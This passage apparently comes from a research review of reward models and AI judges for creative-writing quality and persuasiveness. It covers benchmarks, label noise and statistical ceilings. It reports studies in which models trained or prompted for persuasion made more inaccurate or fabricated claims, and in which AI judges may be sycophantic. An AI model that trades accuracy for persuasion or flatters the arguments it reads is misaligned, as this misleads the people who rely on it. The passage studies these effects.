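| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% |
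| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

With so few pairs, gaps of a few points between judges mean little, and GPT-5.2's 52.7% is consistent with guessing. The rubric made no difference on average, although it may have helped GPT-5.2.

Judges with similar accuracy can fail for different reasons. If a judge changes its choice when the two responses are swapped, the pair counts as half right, which pulls accuracy toward 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on 62% of pairs, which contributed 31 points to its 58.4% accuracy. The other 27.4 points came from the remaining 38% of pairs, so it was right on about 72% of those. By the same calculation, Kimi-K2.6 was right on about 57% of the pairs where its choice was consistent. Position bias was therefore a large part of DeepSeek's problem, while Kimi's choices were fairly consistent but often differed from the annotators'.

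All these judges already have successors, so the best models available at the end of 2026 may do better. But a more capable model isn't always a better judge, since GPT-5.2 did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

### Training on the same readers' labels

Training on labels from the right readers can make a weak judge much more accurate. On LitBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.1% as a zero-shot judge. Fein and colleagues trained a scalar reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on the forum's older stories. It reached 78%, five points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

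The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. The team also trained a small Llama model of about a billion parameters on larger, less carefully filtered sets. Its accuracy levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs and no rule about posting times. Accuracy levelled off at 70% with just over a million pairs that followed the rule but were not balanced for length, and the model usually chose the longer story. The 43,827 carefully filtered pairs gave better results than either set.

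Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on even less data, using 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited. They treated each edited version as the better one and also used the experts' scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. Their best reward model, a small network that reads text but can't generate it, averaged 74.3% on the Writing Quality benchmark.

In a further test, a language model wrote 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts, and the reward model chose the best. Nine professional writers ranked this choice against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The reward model's choice had the best average rank (1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft). Larger score gaps were also more reliable. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts 55% of the time when their scores were within half a point of each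 other, and 80% of the time when the gap was over three points.

However, the 74.3% average includes a score of 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror, where recognising AI text is enough. The average over the other four sets is 67.9%. The same model scored 51.0% on the Chatbot Arena votes, so what it had learned from experts' edits barely helped it predict the public's choices.

A reward model trained on the public's preferences can also fail to predict experts' preferences. Fein and colleagues ran their best LitBench model on the Writing Quality benchmark, and its accuracy fell from 78% to an average of 53%, close to chance. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of the sets and 66.8% on Style Mimic, the only set in which people wrote both texts, as in the model's training data. Both the texts and the readers differed from LitBench's, so the experiment can't separate their effects on accuracy.

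The reward model was much less reliable with AI-written stories, even on LitBench prompts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred its best story to its worst 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin between the top and bottom of 64 stories, but the stories may not have differed much in quality, and crowdworkers may not share the tastes of Reddit users.

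### Whether larger models do better

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as labels. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on three kinds of test. On pairs where one answer had a deliberate flaw, loss fell steadily with more training for models of every size. On questions with a known answer, the largest model improved on every test. On subjective tests, loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

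The subjective tests covered general chatbot answers, with labels from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. Loss can also rise without any drop in accuracy, if a model just becomes more confident in its wrong rankings.

The team attributes this result to style. As the models grew and trained for longer, they relied less on length and formatting, but many of the test labels favoured long, heavily formatted answers. To check this, the team fitted a formula that predicted each label from the gap between the two answers' reward scores and their differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. After this adjustment, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on the human labels, but not on GPT-4's. More training data still didn't help, and the team couldn't fully explain why.

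In the same paper, larger models trained on ordinary preference datasets were only slightly more accurate on subjective judgments, again with style accounted for. Across three datasets, going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes by 1.4 to 2.0 points, compared with 7 to 11 points on difficult knowledge questions.

Changing the source of the labels had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy was 55.1% with Reddit data, 60.2% with Quora and 62.8% with StackExchange, so some forums' votes are more useful than others'. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 62.9%, so the training topic doesn't have to match the test.

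Results on creative writing also give little reason to expect that size alone makes reward models much more accurate. On LitBench, generative reward models that answered without reasoning were about as accurate with one billion parameters as with seven or eight billion. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on the same data, and it was only one point more accurate than the best 8-billion-parameter model, though the two were tested on different pairs.

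### Architecture or training data?

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that reward models may need to write out their reasoning before judging taste, and that models that output a score directly are badly suited to the task. On the English pairs, its three generative reward models averaged 67.0% and its four scalar ones averaged 52.3%. One of the scalar scores may be a copying error, since two different models have identical English results in every genre. The *Rewarding Creativity* study found a similar gap on screenwriters' preferences, where the scalar models it trained for comparison scored close to chance. On what appears to be LitBench, *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a generative reward model that first writes criteria for the prompt, compared with about 78% for scalar models.

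The reward models tested on WritingPreferenceBench differed in base model and training data as well as type of output, and one of the scalar models, AceMath-7B-RM, was built for mathematics. The best scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the English pairs, which is far above chance with 1,200 pairs. It was as good as one of the generative models and better than another.

The generative models also differed greatly from one another. In English, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% and RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B scored 56.8%. Both belong to the same series, have the same number of parameters and reason before judging; they differ mainly in the model they were trained from. Since two models of the same type can be 25 points apart, a 15-point gap between the average of three models and the average of four others is weak evidence about architecture.

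The 81.8% is also in doubt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 59.8% for the same model on the same benchmark, though its figure for the model's DeepSeek-based counterpart, 57.4%, is close to the original. The reason for the 22-point discrepancy is unclear, but if the lower figure is right, the best scalar model is more accurate than this one. The paper's own generative reward model, Rubric-ARM, which writes a rubric before judging, scored 63.2%, the highest in the comparison and less than a point above RM-Mistral-7B.

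Studies that trained both scalar and generative models on the same labels give a fairer comparison. On LitBench, the best model of each kind scored about 78%, with the scalar model marginally ahead. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a small scalar model on experts' scores, and it reached 73.4%. Their generative versions of Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same edited paragraphs, scored between 47.9% and 70.2%. Both results contradict the claim that a scalar model can't learn taste.

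That claim is also doubtful for a more basic reason. A scalar model can't represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), but the labels in these two benchmarks leave little room for them. Every LitBench story has a vote count, so a scalar model that predicted the counts perfectly would get every pair right. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators scored each answer separately, so one number per answer should reproduce nearly all of those labels too. The right numbers may be hard to learn, but a scalar model's design doesn't prevent it from learning them.

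Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on how the model learns to reason. When Fein and colleagues trained generative models to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, accuracy on LitBench fell from about 78% to 72%. Raychev and colleagues compared several methods on a 4-billion-parameter model, using their evaluator's labels for LitBench stories. The untrained model scored 60.0%, imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. The harm on LitBench may therefore have come from copying another model's explanations rather than from reasoning itself. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiments, though, adding explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the training data raised the accuracy of the Llama model trained on pairs from 57.6% to 67.3% when the model had to write an explanation itself, and to 70.2% when the explanation was part of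 its input during training.

Scalar models can also judge writing very well when the criteria are explicit. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 answer writing prompts with five requirements each, such as a tone or a format. They then had it answer again with one, two, three and four of the requirements removed, which gave five answers with a known order. A 7-billion-parameter scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss reproduced that order with a rank correlation of 94.6 out of 100, compared with 95.7 for human annotators. The model had an advantage because the team made its training pairs the same way as the test. But the result makes it unlikely that scalar models generally struggle with long prose.

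The evidence that training data greatly affects accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that architecture does. The main reason to think architecture might also have a large effect is that the scalar models in *Rewarding Creativity* stayed near chance even after training. A decisive experiment would train scalar and generative models from the same base model on the same annotators' labels, then test both on new pairs labelled by those annotators and by other readers.

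## Persuasiveness: text that sounds convincing and text that changes minds

A "persuasiveness" label can record how persuasive a text's wording seems, which of two arguments a reader finds more convincing, or how much a reader's stated opinion changes. A reward model that predicts one of these well may be nearly useless for predicting another.

Suppose a team labels two tram essays in all three ways (the figures are invented). Essay A uses rhetorical questions and urgent appeals, while essay B is a plain account of journey times and costs. Annotators trained in analysing texts rate A's language as more persuasive. Of 100 residents who read both essays, 55 find A more convincing. The team then asks other residents to rate their support for the tram line from 1 to 7, gives each of them one essay, and asks again. Support rises by 0.2 points among those who read A and by 0.5 among those who read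 B. The first two labels therefore favour A and the third favours B, though none of them is mistaken.

A reward model trained on the labels for wording could then do badly on a test of opinion change, because the training and test labels record different things under the same name (a construct mismatch).

The three meanings overlap. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored texts from four datasets that define success differently, using 15 rhetorical features such as evidence, politeness and urgency. Some features were associated with success across datasets, while the effect of others depended on the topic and the side the text argued for.

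### Wording that seems persuasive

People agree fairly well about persuasive wording. Pauli and colleagues built Persuasive-Pairs, a dataset of 2,697 pairs, each made up of a short text and an AI rewrite meant to sound more or less persuasive. Three annotators judged each pair, choosing the text with the more persuasive language and rating it marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. They could not declare a tie. The researchers define persuasive language as a style of writing that aims to influence the reader, and they don't measure whether it succeeds.

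They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure that corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Persuasive-Pairs reached 0.61. On its six-point scale, a one-step difference between two annotators counts as a smaller disagreement than ratings at opposite ends.

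The study's design helped raise this figure. Each pair contained a deliberate rewrite, so the difference was often easy to see. The annotators had degrees in the arts or humanities, and the team collected 15.9% of the annotations again because an annotator had failed the check questions or agreed too little with the others.

A model can learn these judgments from a few thousand pairs. Pauli and colleagues trained a small language model to read both texts and predict the annotators' average score. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the real scores, compared with 0.388 for a rule that used only the difference in length. It also did well on sources it had not been trained on.

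High accuracy on this kind of label is weak evidence that a model can predict which text changes minds. The trained model rated Llama 3's rewrites as much more persuasive when Llama 3 was told it was a journalist for a tabloid than when it was told it was a journalist for a scientific magazine. These scores don't show which version a sceptical reader would trust.

Agreement was also weaker when the original texts were real arguments from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. When models tried to make these texts more persuasive, the annotators' majority choice matched the intended one no better than chance. The team suspect that jargon made these texts harder for both the models and the annotators.

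### Choosing the more convincing argument

Agreement drops sharply when readers choose between two whole arguments. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote arguments for banning single-use plastics, and 288 people each chose between the two arguments in 10 pairs from a set of 50. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, for an alpha of 0.118. Alpha is this low because people disagreed 44% of the time and would disagree about 50% of the time by chance, which gives about 1 − 44/50 = 0.12.

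GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, matched the majority's choice on 72.0% of the pairs, even though individual readers barely agreed with each other. This is possible because each pair had about 58 votes, so the majority can be fairly clear even when two readers often disagree. For example, if readers split two to one on every pair, any two of them would agree about 56% of the time. The team also compared the judge with each participant in turn, to see which was closer to the remaining participants' choices. The judge did at least as well as the participant 84.1% of the time.

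This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI labels of what most readers would choose. But the 72% comes from 50 pairs, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way, and the comparison covered one topic and one judge. The same language model also wrote all the arguments, so the two arguments in some pairs may have been about equally convincing.

Other studies have found similarly low agreement. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowdworkers compared the persuasiveness of 22 interlocutors, with an inter-annotator alpha of 0.188. The paper attributes the disagreement to the subjective nature of persuasiveness rather than annotation noise, but either could produce a low alpha. The overall ranking was nevertheless highly stable, which suggests that the crowdworkers shared some preferences that emerged once enough votes were averaged.

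Asking people to score one item at a time may work even worse. Annotators for *PVP* (2025), a dataset of images meant to persuade, rated each image from 0 to 10. Their average agreement on a measure similar to alpha was −0.027, and stayed close to zero after the team grouped the scores into low, medium and high. They agreed more about warnings, such as not swimming in deep water, than about messages that depend on personal values or circumstances, such as saving on food. Images may differ from text here, but the result is a reason to prefer comparisons to individual scores.

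In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that language models did about as well as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones in online debates, and that combining several models' predictions did better. But matching human performance may not require much skill if one person is a poor guide to what another finds convincing.

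### Opinions before and after reading

People can call an argument convincing without being persuaded by it, so to measure opinion change, a researcher has to ask them what they think of the issue, not the text.

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) measured how much arguments changed readers' minds. The team chose 28 topics on which people were unlikely to have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. Crowdworkers and five Claude models then wrote arguments of about 250 words for each of the 56 claims. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and its persuasiveness score was the average change in their ratings.

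Newer Claude models wrote more persuasive arguments than older ones of the same class. The most persuasive, Claude 3 Opus, scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. As a control, Anthropic also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and the participants' ratings hardly changed. This suggests that inattention and random answers don't explain the average effect. The control is weaker evidence against politeness, because readers may be more willing to report a change of mind on a question without a known answer. Anthropic acknowledges that some participants may have felt pressure to appear persuadable.

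Anthropic also tried to automate the experiment by replacing the readers with language models. The models' scores did not correlate well with the human ones, and the team suggest three possible reasons. Models may favour their own arguments over human ones. They may be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever argument they read. Or they may lack the social understanding needed to judge persuasion.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors. A model that favours its own writing would overrate AI arguments compared with human ones, but it could still rank the AI arguments correctly against each other. A sycophantic model would give almost every argument a high score, leaving little variation to compare with the human scores. A model with no social understanding could err in any direction.

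### Whether readers predict one another

All three explanations attribute the mismatch with human scores to the models. But a model can match those scores only if they are consistent enough to predict, and an informal reanalysis of Anthropic's public data suggests they were not.

In the reanalysis, when two readers gave a claim the same starting rating and then read the same argument, one reader's change in rating barely predicted the other's. Much of the apparent agreement came from the many readers whose ratings hadn't changed. Three OpenAI models also predicted a reader's final rating from the claim, the argument and the starting rating. They overestimated how much the arguments would persuade readers, but their predictions were almost as closely related to a reader's change as another reader's change was.

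Almost any judge would look poor against these scores, so Anthropic's negative result is only weak evidence that language models can't judge persuasiveness, and it isn't evidence that they can.

The public dataset covers 75 claims, although Anthropic describes 56. The other 19 are probably the indisputable control claims. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,939 ratings, while Gong and colleagues count 3,882. The difference is 57, or three ratings for each of 19 claims. Those 57 ratings are less than 2% of the data, so they should have little effect on the reanalysis.

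Several features of the experiment made individual scores noisy. Most readers moved by one point or not at all, perhaps because they remembered their first answer and stayed close to it. Someone who started at 7 could not move up. Mood and attention also affect ratings, and averaging over three readers doesn't remove much of this noise. If such causes typically move one reader's rating by about a point, the average of three readers will typically be off by about 0.6 points, which could easily exceed the real difference between two competent arguments.

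The same ratings are much more useful when averaged across many arguments. Each Claude model wrote four arguments per claim, so its overall score averages about 670 ratings. That is enough to compare model generations, but three ratings per argument are far too few to tell which of two arguments is better. A team that turned this dataset into preference pairs would get many ties and many nearly random labels, even though the ratings came from real readers.

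Readers' opinions might also change by different amounts because different arguments persuade different people. Anthropic mentions this possibility, which would call for a different remedy, such as a separate reward model for each group of readers. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small benefit from tailoring arguments to the listener. They gave some chatbots information about the participant, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for holding it. Chatbots without this information moved opinions by 8.5 percentage points, and those with it moved them by 0.43 points more. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, tailoring should have helped more, unless the chatbots were bad at it. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic's readers may therefore be noise, which more readers per argument would reduce.

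### Changed views on a forum

Change My View provides another kind of label for opinion change. When a reply changes the original poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Posters choose the topic and explain their reasons at length, so they probably care more about the question than a paid reader does. But each label comes from only one person.

Labruna and colleagues used 4,263 pairs of replies from the forum, each with one reply that earned a delta and a similar one from the same discussion that didn't. Language models given both replies together tended to choose the second one regardless of content, so the team had the models score each reply separately from 1 to 10. Five models gave the reply with the delta the higher score in only 53.8% to 56.7% of pairs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at 55.5%, did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The models made better predictions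 when they first analysed how each reply used six persuasion strategies, such as oversimplifying the issue or attacking someone's reputation.

More recent models still do poorly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,016 pairs of replies, showing them each reply separately. The models had to answer as the original poster and say whether the reply had changed their view. Their agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had earned a delta, so the models were right on about 54% to 59% of them.

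Chen and colleagues conclude that models and people respond to arguments in structurally different ways, but low agreement alone wouldn't prove this. Nobody asked other people to judge the same replies, so it is unclear how well even a thoughtful forum member would have done. The labels are also imperfect, because a reply counts as a failure if it changed the poster's mind only after further discussion, and a small concession counts the same as a complete reversal. The models had no information about the posters beyond what was in their posts.

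The features associated with success are better evidence. Replies that brought in new content, measured by how few words they shared with the original post, were more likely to succeed with the posters but less likely to succeed with the models. Confident words such as "certainly" helped with the posters but made no clear difference with the models. Inclusive words such as "we" and "our" hurt a reply's chances with the models but not with the posters. Random label errors would weaken such patterns but wouldn't normally reverse them. The models' judgments also agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters', which is consistent with the models sharing a way of judging that differs from people's.

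Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to succeed with both posters and models. The gap between posters and models looked largest for replies that relied on emotion alone, which changed the view of 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of models on average. These made up 1% of replies, or about 60, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

The prompt also made a large difference. When the team reran the experiment with the models as outside observers, predicting whether the reply would change the poster's view, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of its judgments and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly accepted a reply in 8.6% and wrongly rejected one in 38.2%, so its total error rate stayed about the same, but most of its errors were now wrong rejections.

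An AI labeller's general readiness to be persuaded affects both texts in a preference pair, so it matters less than a preference for the wrong cues. A labeller that accepts nearly every argument could still score two tram essays in the right order, but one that marks down unfamiliar points would consistently choose the wrong essay for readers who want to hear something new. The observer prompt may be the better choice for labelling because it brought most of the models' cues closer to the posters', though it widened the gap on some, including reply length.

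### A reward model trained on measured opinion change

In their work for the UK AI Security Institute, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the mismatch by measuring opinion change. They used this measure both to train their reward model and to test the chatbots whose replies the model selected. Participants rated their agreement with several political statements from 0 to 100, and the team compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

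The reward model raised the persuasive effect of open Llama models by 2.32 points, a large gain relative to the 7.3 points they achieved without it. The smaller Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained 0.63 points on top of 9.8, but the gain was inconsistent, with essentially no effect (−0.08 points) in one experiment and a gain of 0.80 in another. The team suggest that commercial models may write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between.

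These gains can't be converted into a pairwise accuracy, because the chatbots made several choices per conversation and the gains are averages over thousands of conversations. A reward model that was right only somewhat more often than chance about each reply might still produce a noticeable gain overall.

The team trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues, but the gain of 0.26 points was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that some participants were easy to persuade, and imitation copies the chatbot's replies from those conversations too. A reward model trained on a wider range of outcomes is more likely to learn which replies persuaded people.

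Essays are probably harder to label this way than conversations. A 200-word message moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, while conversations with the same models had effects 41% and 52% larger. Two competent essays on the same side are likely to differ by only a fraction of a single message's effect, so a team would need many readers to measure the difference.

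The results also hint at how much sounding persuasive can differ from changing minds. In the same experiments, chatbots told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (connecting the issue to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the listener's own views) did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, though both are well regarded among researchers. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Anthropic had likewise found that rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than logical reasoning and evidence.

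A label for persuasive wording could easily favour the style that is less effective at changing minds, since many of the texts in Persuasive-Pairs came from propaganda and clickbait. None of these studies labelled the same texts for both wording and opinion change, so how often this happens is unknown. A team could run that comparison on a few dozen tram essays before paying for thousands of labels.

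### More persuasive and less accurate

Training on opinion change can make a model less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Using the reward model with the Llama models lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the models to imitate successful conversations raised that share by 4.89 points but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

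Other methods showed the same pattern, sometimes with much larger losses in accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. When the newer version was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

False claims may be a side effect of making more claims rather than a cause of the added persuasion. To test this, the team told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. Across all the experiments, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more opinion change once the team accounted for the total number of claims.

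Anthropic's results seem to conflict with this, because its most persuasive prompt overall let the model invent facts and sources. The two findings may be compatible, though. Anthropic compared that prompt with others that didn't all emphasize evidence, so the invented material may have worked because it looked like evidence, and true facts might have worked as well.

Labels that record only opinion change don't train a reward model to score true claims above false ones. If readers believe an essay's claim that the tram will carry 9,000 passengers a day, the figure will raise the essay's score even if it has no basis. A team that wants its essays to be honest as well as persuasive has to check their accuracy separately.

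## What a near-chance score can mean

Suppose a team trains a reward model for persuasiveness on 5,000 contrastive pairs of essays about local issues, such as whether to build a tram line. The reward model is right on 96% of new pairs made the same way. The team then collects 300 pairs of competent essays by human writers and asks one reader per pair to choose the more convincing essay. The reward model agrees with the reader on 159 pairs, or 53%.

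A model that really picks the more convincing essay 70% of the time could easily score near chance on this test, because the test is small and individual readers are inconsistent. The score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about persuasiveness.

### What 300 pairs can show

A different 300 pairs would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

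standard error = √( accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of pairs ) = √( 0.53 × 0.47 / 300 ) ≈ 2.9 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 47% to 59%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Someone tossing a coin would match 159 or more of the labels about one time in six.

On small tests this formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that also gives sensible results when a model gets everything right. For 159 out of 300 the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson interval also runs from 47% to 59%.

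Related pairs are a bigger problem. If the 300 pairs cover only 30 issues, with ten pairs each, a model that misjudges one pair about trams may misjudge the other nine too. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results on the same issue would widen the interval to about 45–61%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters also fails on small tests.

To plan a larger test, the team can work out how many pairs it needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power, at the usual 5% level). If the model's expected score is p, then

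pairs needed ≈ ( (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )²

Telling a score of 55% from 50% takes roughly 780 pairs, while 53% takes about 2,200 and 60% about 190. With 300 pairs, a model with an expected score of 55% would produce a significant result only about 40% of the time.

An AI judge could cheaply label thousands more pairs, which would narrow the confidence interval, but the interval might be centered on the wrong accuracy. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on raw AI-judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge and the humans agreed almost perfectly. Arawjo recommends using a smaller set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it.

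### The noise ceiling

Collecting more pairs doesn't help with wrong labels. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of test labels that are wrong. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

This is a simple case of a classical formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives for labellers whose two kinds of error have different rates. It is easier to interpret when rearranged:

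observed accuracy − 0.5 = (a − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

Wrong labels shrink the model's lead over guessing. If a third of the labels are wrong, only a third of the lead remains.

The team can't count the wrong labels directly, but it can estimate e by having two people judge the same pairs. Suppose that each is wrong with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

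agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

When Bamberger and colleagues asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, this agreement was 56%. Setting the formula equal to 0.56 gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.12, so 1 − 2e is about 0.35 and e is about 0.33. If the tram readers are equally inconsistent, a perfect model would score about 67%. A model that is right 70% of the time would score 0.70 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.33, or about 57%, which is inside the team's interval.

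If the error rate is known, the team can also correct the score, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Correcting the 53% for label noise gives an estimated true accuracy of about 59%, with an interval from 42% to 75%. This interval is nearly three times as wide as the original, and would be wider still if it included uncertainty about e. So the model could be fairly good, though not excellent, and still score 53% because of noisy labels.

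In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork measure the loss by how many noisy test labels are worth one perfect label. For a model close to chance, this number is 1 / (1 − 2e)², or about eight in the tram case, so the team's 300 pairs are worth roughly 36 perfectly labelled ones.

### More readers per pair

Taking the majority vote of three readers removes some of the errors. The majority is wrong if exactly two readers are wrong or all three are:

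majority error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

When e is 0.33, this is about 25%. The table also shows how many pairs and individual judgments the team would need to distinguish a 70% model from guessing, again with 80% power.

| Readers per pair | Wrong labels | Score of a perfect model | Score of a 70% model | Pairs needed | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 57% | 410 | 410 |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 60% | 195 | 585 |
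| 5 | 20% | 80% | 62% | 135 | 675 |

If the team has only 300 suitable pairs, extra readers help. But if it can easily find more pairs and mainly pays for readers' time, one judgment on each of many pairs is a better use of money. The team would still need a second judgment on some pairs to estimate e.

The calculation closely matched the result in one real case. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI study, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported that people labelling summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, and also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time where enough people had judged the same pairs. From these two figures, the formulas predict that the majority of three labellers would agree with the researchers 78% of the time, and the actual figure was 77%.

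### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard, which is rarely true. Readers might instead agree completely on 12% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two readers would then agree on 12% + 44% = 56% of pairs, as before, but a perfect model would match a single reader only 56% of the time. So when two readers agree 56% of the time, the ceiling can be from 56% to 67%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Bamberger and colleagues had about 58 votes per pair, so they could measure the splits directly. On average, 65.2% of readers sided with the majority, so the real ceiling was close to the top of that range.

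Labels are also more likely to be wrong when two texts are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) analyses an example in which one language model writes both answers and their quality follows a bell curve. With a moderate spread in quality and moderately skilled annotators, 67.5% of the labels are right. Doubling either the spread or the annotators' sensitivity to differences in quality raises this to 77.8%. A noise ceiling therefore depends on the pairs being compared as much as on the people who judge them.

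Differences in difficulty can also make the formula predict too low a score. Suppose that readers are guessing on half of the tram pairs and agree 62% of the time on the others, for 56% overall. A model that is right on 90% of the clearer pairs and half of the close ones is right 70% of the time. The formula predicts a score of 57% for this model, but it would score about 60%, which is just outside the team's interval. The score is higher because most of the model's mistakes fall on pairs whose labels are random.

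Readers can also share a bias, such as a preference for longer essays. Their agreement would then make the labels look more accurate than they are, and a reward model with the same bias would get an inflated score. Lam and Stork derive upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for cases where the labeller and the model make errors that aren't independent.

### How persuasiveness compares with other tasks

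The 56% is low even for preference data. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. After discussing the pairs, they agreed about 95% of the time, though discussion can sway people toward a colleague's view as well as correct mistakes.

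| Agreement between two people | Score of a perfect model | Score of a 70% model |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (persuasive arguments) | 67% | 57% |
| 65% (hardest summaries) | 77% | 61% |
| 80% (easiest summaries) | 89% | 65% |

A reward model could thus be equally good at both tasks but look much worse at judging persuasion. However, the difference in agreement is partly because Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, whereas Bamberger and colleagues made everyone choose.

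Agreement also depends on the mix of texts. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared six AI systems that write research reports, several of them similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the comparison covered only a strong, a middling and a weak system. The tram team should therefore have two people judge some of its own pairs rather than rely on a figure from arguments about plastics.

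An accuracy ceiling is hard to state even with several votes on every pair. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs, and 47% of the pairs split three to two. They give two ceilings for a model that predicts the majority. One is 74.1%, the average share of designers who sided with the majority. The other is 76.7%, the accuracy of a model that gets all the clearer pairs right and guesses on the three-to-two splits.

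Both numbers are only rough guides. If five people chose their labels by tossing coins, either method would give a "ceiling" of 69%, because five votes always have a majority. No model could reliably beat 50% on those labels. But a model that had learned the designers' shared taste should do better than guessing on three-to-two splits, so it could exceed 76.7%.

### Competing explanations

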